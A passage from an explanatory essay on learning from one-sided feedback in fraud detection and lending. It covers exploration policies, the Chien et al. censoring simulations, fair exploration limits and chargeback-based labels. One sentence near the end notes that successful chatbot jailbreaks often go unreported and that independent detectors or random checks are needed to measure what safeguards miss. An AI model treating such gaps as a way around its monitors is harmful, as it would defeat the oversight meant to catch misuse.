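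Grant and Leslie replace the fixed checking rate with Thompson sampling. For each payment, the learner draws one model at random from those consistent with the data so far, favouring the more plausible ones. It checks the payment if, under that model, the expected loss from letting the payment through exceeds the cost of checking it. Checks then concentrate on payments where plausible models disagree. If fraud follows a logistic model that never changes, the expected extra cost over T payments with d features is of order √(dT log T).

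*Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007), which includes spam filtering among its applications, found that the general conversion may also request more labels than a learner needs in practice. Methods that choose which labels to request needed fewer, and so did unmodified margin-based classifiers.

### Experiments with exploration, and who bears the cost

Lenders see repayment only from the applicants they accept, so exploration means lending to people the model would reject. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) uses "censoring" to mean the persistent rejection of a group, which prevents the lender from ever observing that group's outcomes.

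A simulated lender retrained a logistic regression over 12 periods, with 100 new applicants in each. A group making up 15% of applicants started at a disadvantage because the initial data included none of its members who had repaid. In one simulation, the lender without exploration never approved anyone from the group. Its AUC was 0.795 on the applicants it had accepted but 0.671 on the whole population. A lender that started with representative data had AUCs of 0.779 and 0.777, so it would have looked slightly worse than the first lender if judged only on accepted applicants.

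Chien and colleagues then let the lender approve 1% of rejected applicants, chosen either uniformly at random or with a preference for those with the lowest scores. The table shows the true AUC in two simulations. With representative data, the lender would have approved 59% of the group in the first simulation and 34% in the second.

| Policy | First simulation | Second simulation |
|---|---|---|
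| No exploration | 0.671 | 0.707 |
| 1% of rejected applicants, uniformly | 0.738 | 0.742 |
| 1%, favouring the lowest scores | 0.744 | 0.712 |
| Representative data from the start | 0.777 | 0.774 |

Uniform exploration recovered more than half of the lost AUC in the first simulation and about half in the second. Favouring the lowest scores recovered slightly more in the first simulation but hardly any in the second. A likely reason is that the lowest-scoring members of the group in the second simulation really were poor risks, so their defaults seemed to confirm the model's mistakenly low scores for the others.

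In the first simulation, exploration raised both the lender's gains and its losses by about 20% compared with no exploration. Starting with representative data raised gains by 30% and left losses unchanged.

Small groups can also take a very long time to appear in the data. If a lender rejects 100 people per period, 1% of them belong to a censored group, and it approves 1% of rejections at random, it would wait 100 periods on average to approve one member of the group, by Chien and colleagues' calculation. One example would not be enough to correct the model. A bank with 98,705 unflagged payments would see more examples, because a 1% audit would include about ten payments per round from a group that makes up 1% of them.

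Much of the harm may fall on the people selected. Chien and colleagues warn that an applicant may take the offer of a loan as a sign that they can repay it, then default and damage their credit record. Favouring applicants with the lowest scores exposes those most likely to default to this harm. Random decisions also treat identical applicants differently, which is hard to explain to them and may be unlawful in some settings. In medicine, exploration can subject patients to unnecessary tests.

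For the fraud detector, the simple audit means investigating about 1,996 honest payments to find four frauds, which more than doubles the investigators' workload. If they phone every cardholder, they also disturb nearly 2,000 honest customers. A bank that blocks flagged payments automatically must also release some of them to check its flags. Releasing a random 5% of the 1,295 flagged payments would let through about 65, of which 40 would be fraudulent.

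Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, propose a method that lets the operator set in advance a maximum share of accepted samples that turn out to be mistakes. The method uses a classifier for kinds of sample whose outcomes it has seen often enough, and explores among the others. They prove that it respects the limit in expectation, that it explores every group, and that the classifier converges to the best one that meets the limit. On data about incomes and German loans, the method found more true positives in every group with a small loss of overall utility.

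The limit would leave a fraud detector little room to explore. In the running example, 38% of checks are already false alarms. If the bank set the limit at 50%, it could add about 305 exploratory checks per round, and that many random checks would find a missed fraud in fewer than half of rounds. The approach suits lending better, because many rejected applicants would have repaid.

### Labels that arrive without a check

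Chargebacks and other late reports can provide much of the information an audit would, at little extra cost. If reports of the 200 missed frauds arrive at the pace that Ant observed, the bank will have received about 131 after 30 days. Dividing 131 by 0.655, the share of reports that normally arrive by then, gives an estimate of 200 missed frauds with a standard error of about 10, compared with 98 for the 2,000-payment audit.

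The bank can use the same share in training. With the negative weights, a missed fraud reported within 30 days counts about 1.5 times as fraud and −0.5 times as benign. This assumes that all kinds of fraud take equally long to report. If a new scheme takes longer to notice, the bank will underestimate how common it is when it most needs examples of it.

Waiting longer makes the labels more complete but leaves out the newest fraud. Checking recent payments near the threshold is therefore still useful for training, even when reports are good enough for measurement.

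Some positives never produce a report. Fraudsters may open several accounts to see which ones pass the checks, then abandon the rest. Tittelfitz points out that abandoned accounts may look fraudulent but never do anything that would justify a fraud label, and that fraudsters could create them deliberately to corrupt the training data. A successful jailbreak usually has no victim who would complain to the chatbot company. A second detector that never trains on the first one's labels, like the one Piet and colleagues built, can find some of these cases, but only a random check can measure what both miss.

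When reports cover most fraud, the bank can audit only payments that have gone unreported for 120 days. Even then, unreported fraud is hard to count. If the running example's unflagged payments included 50 unreported frauds, the bank would find about one by checking 2,000 payments at random.
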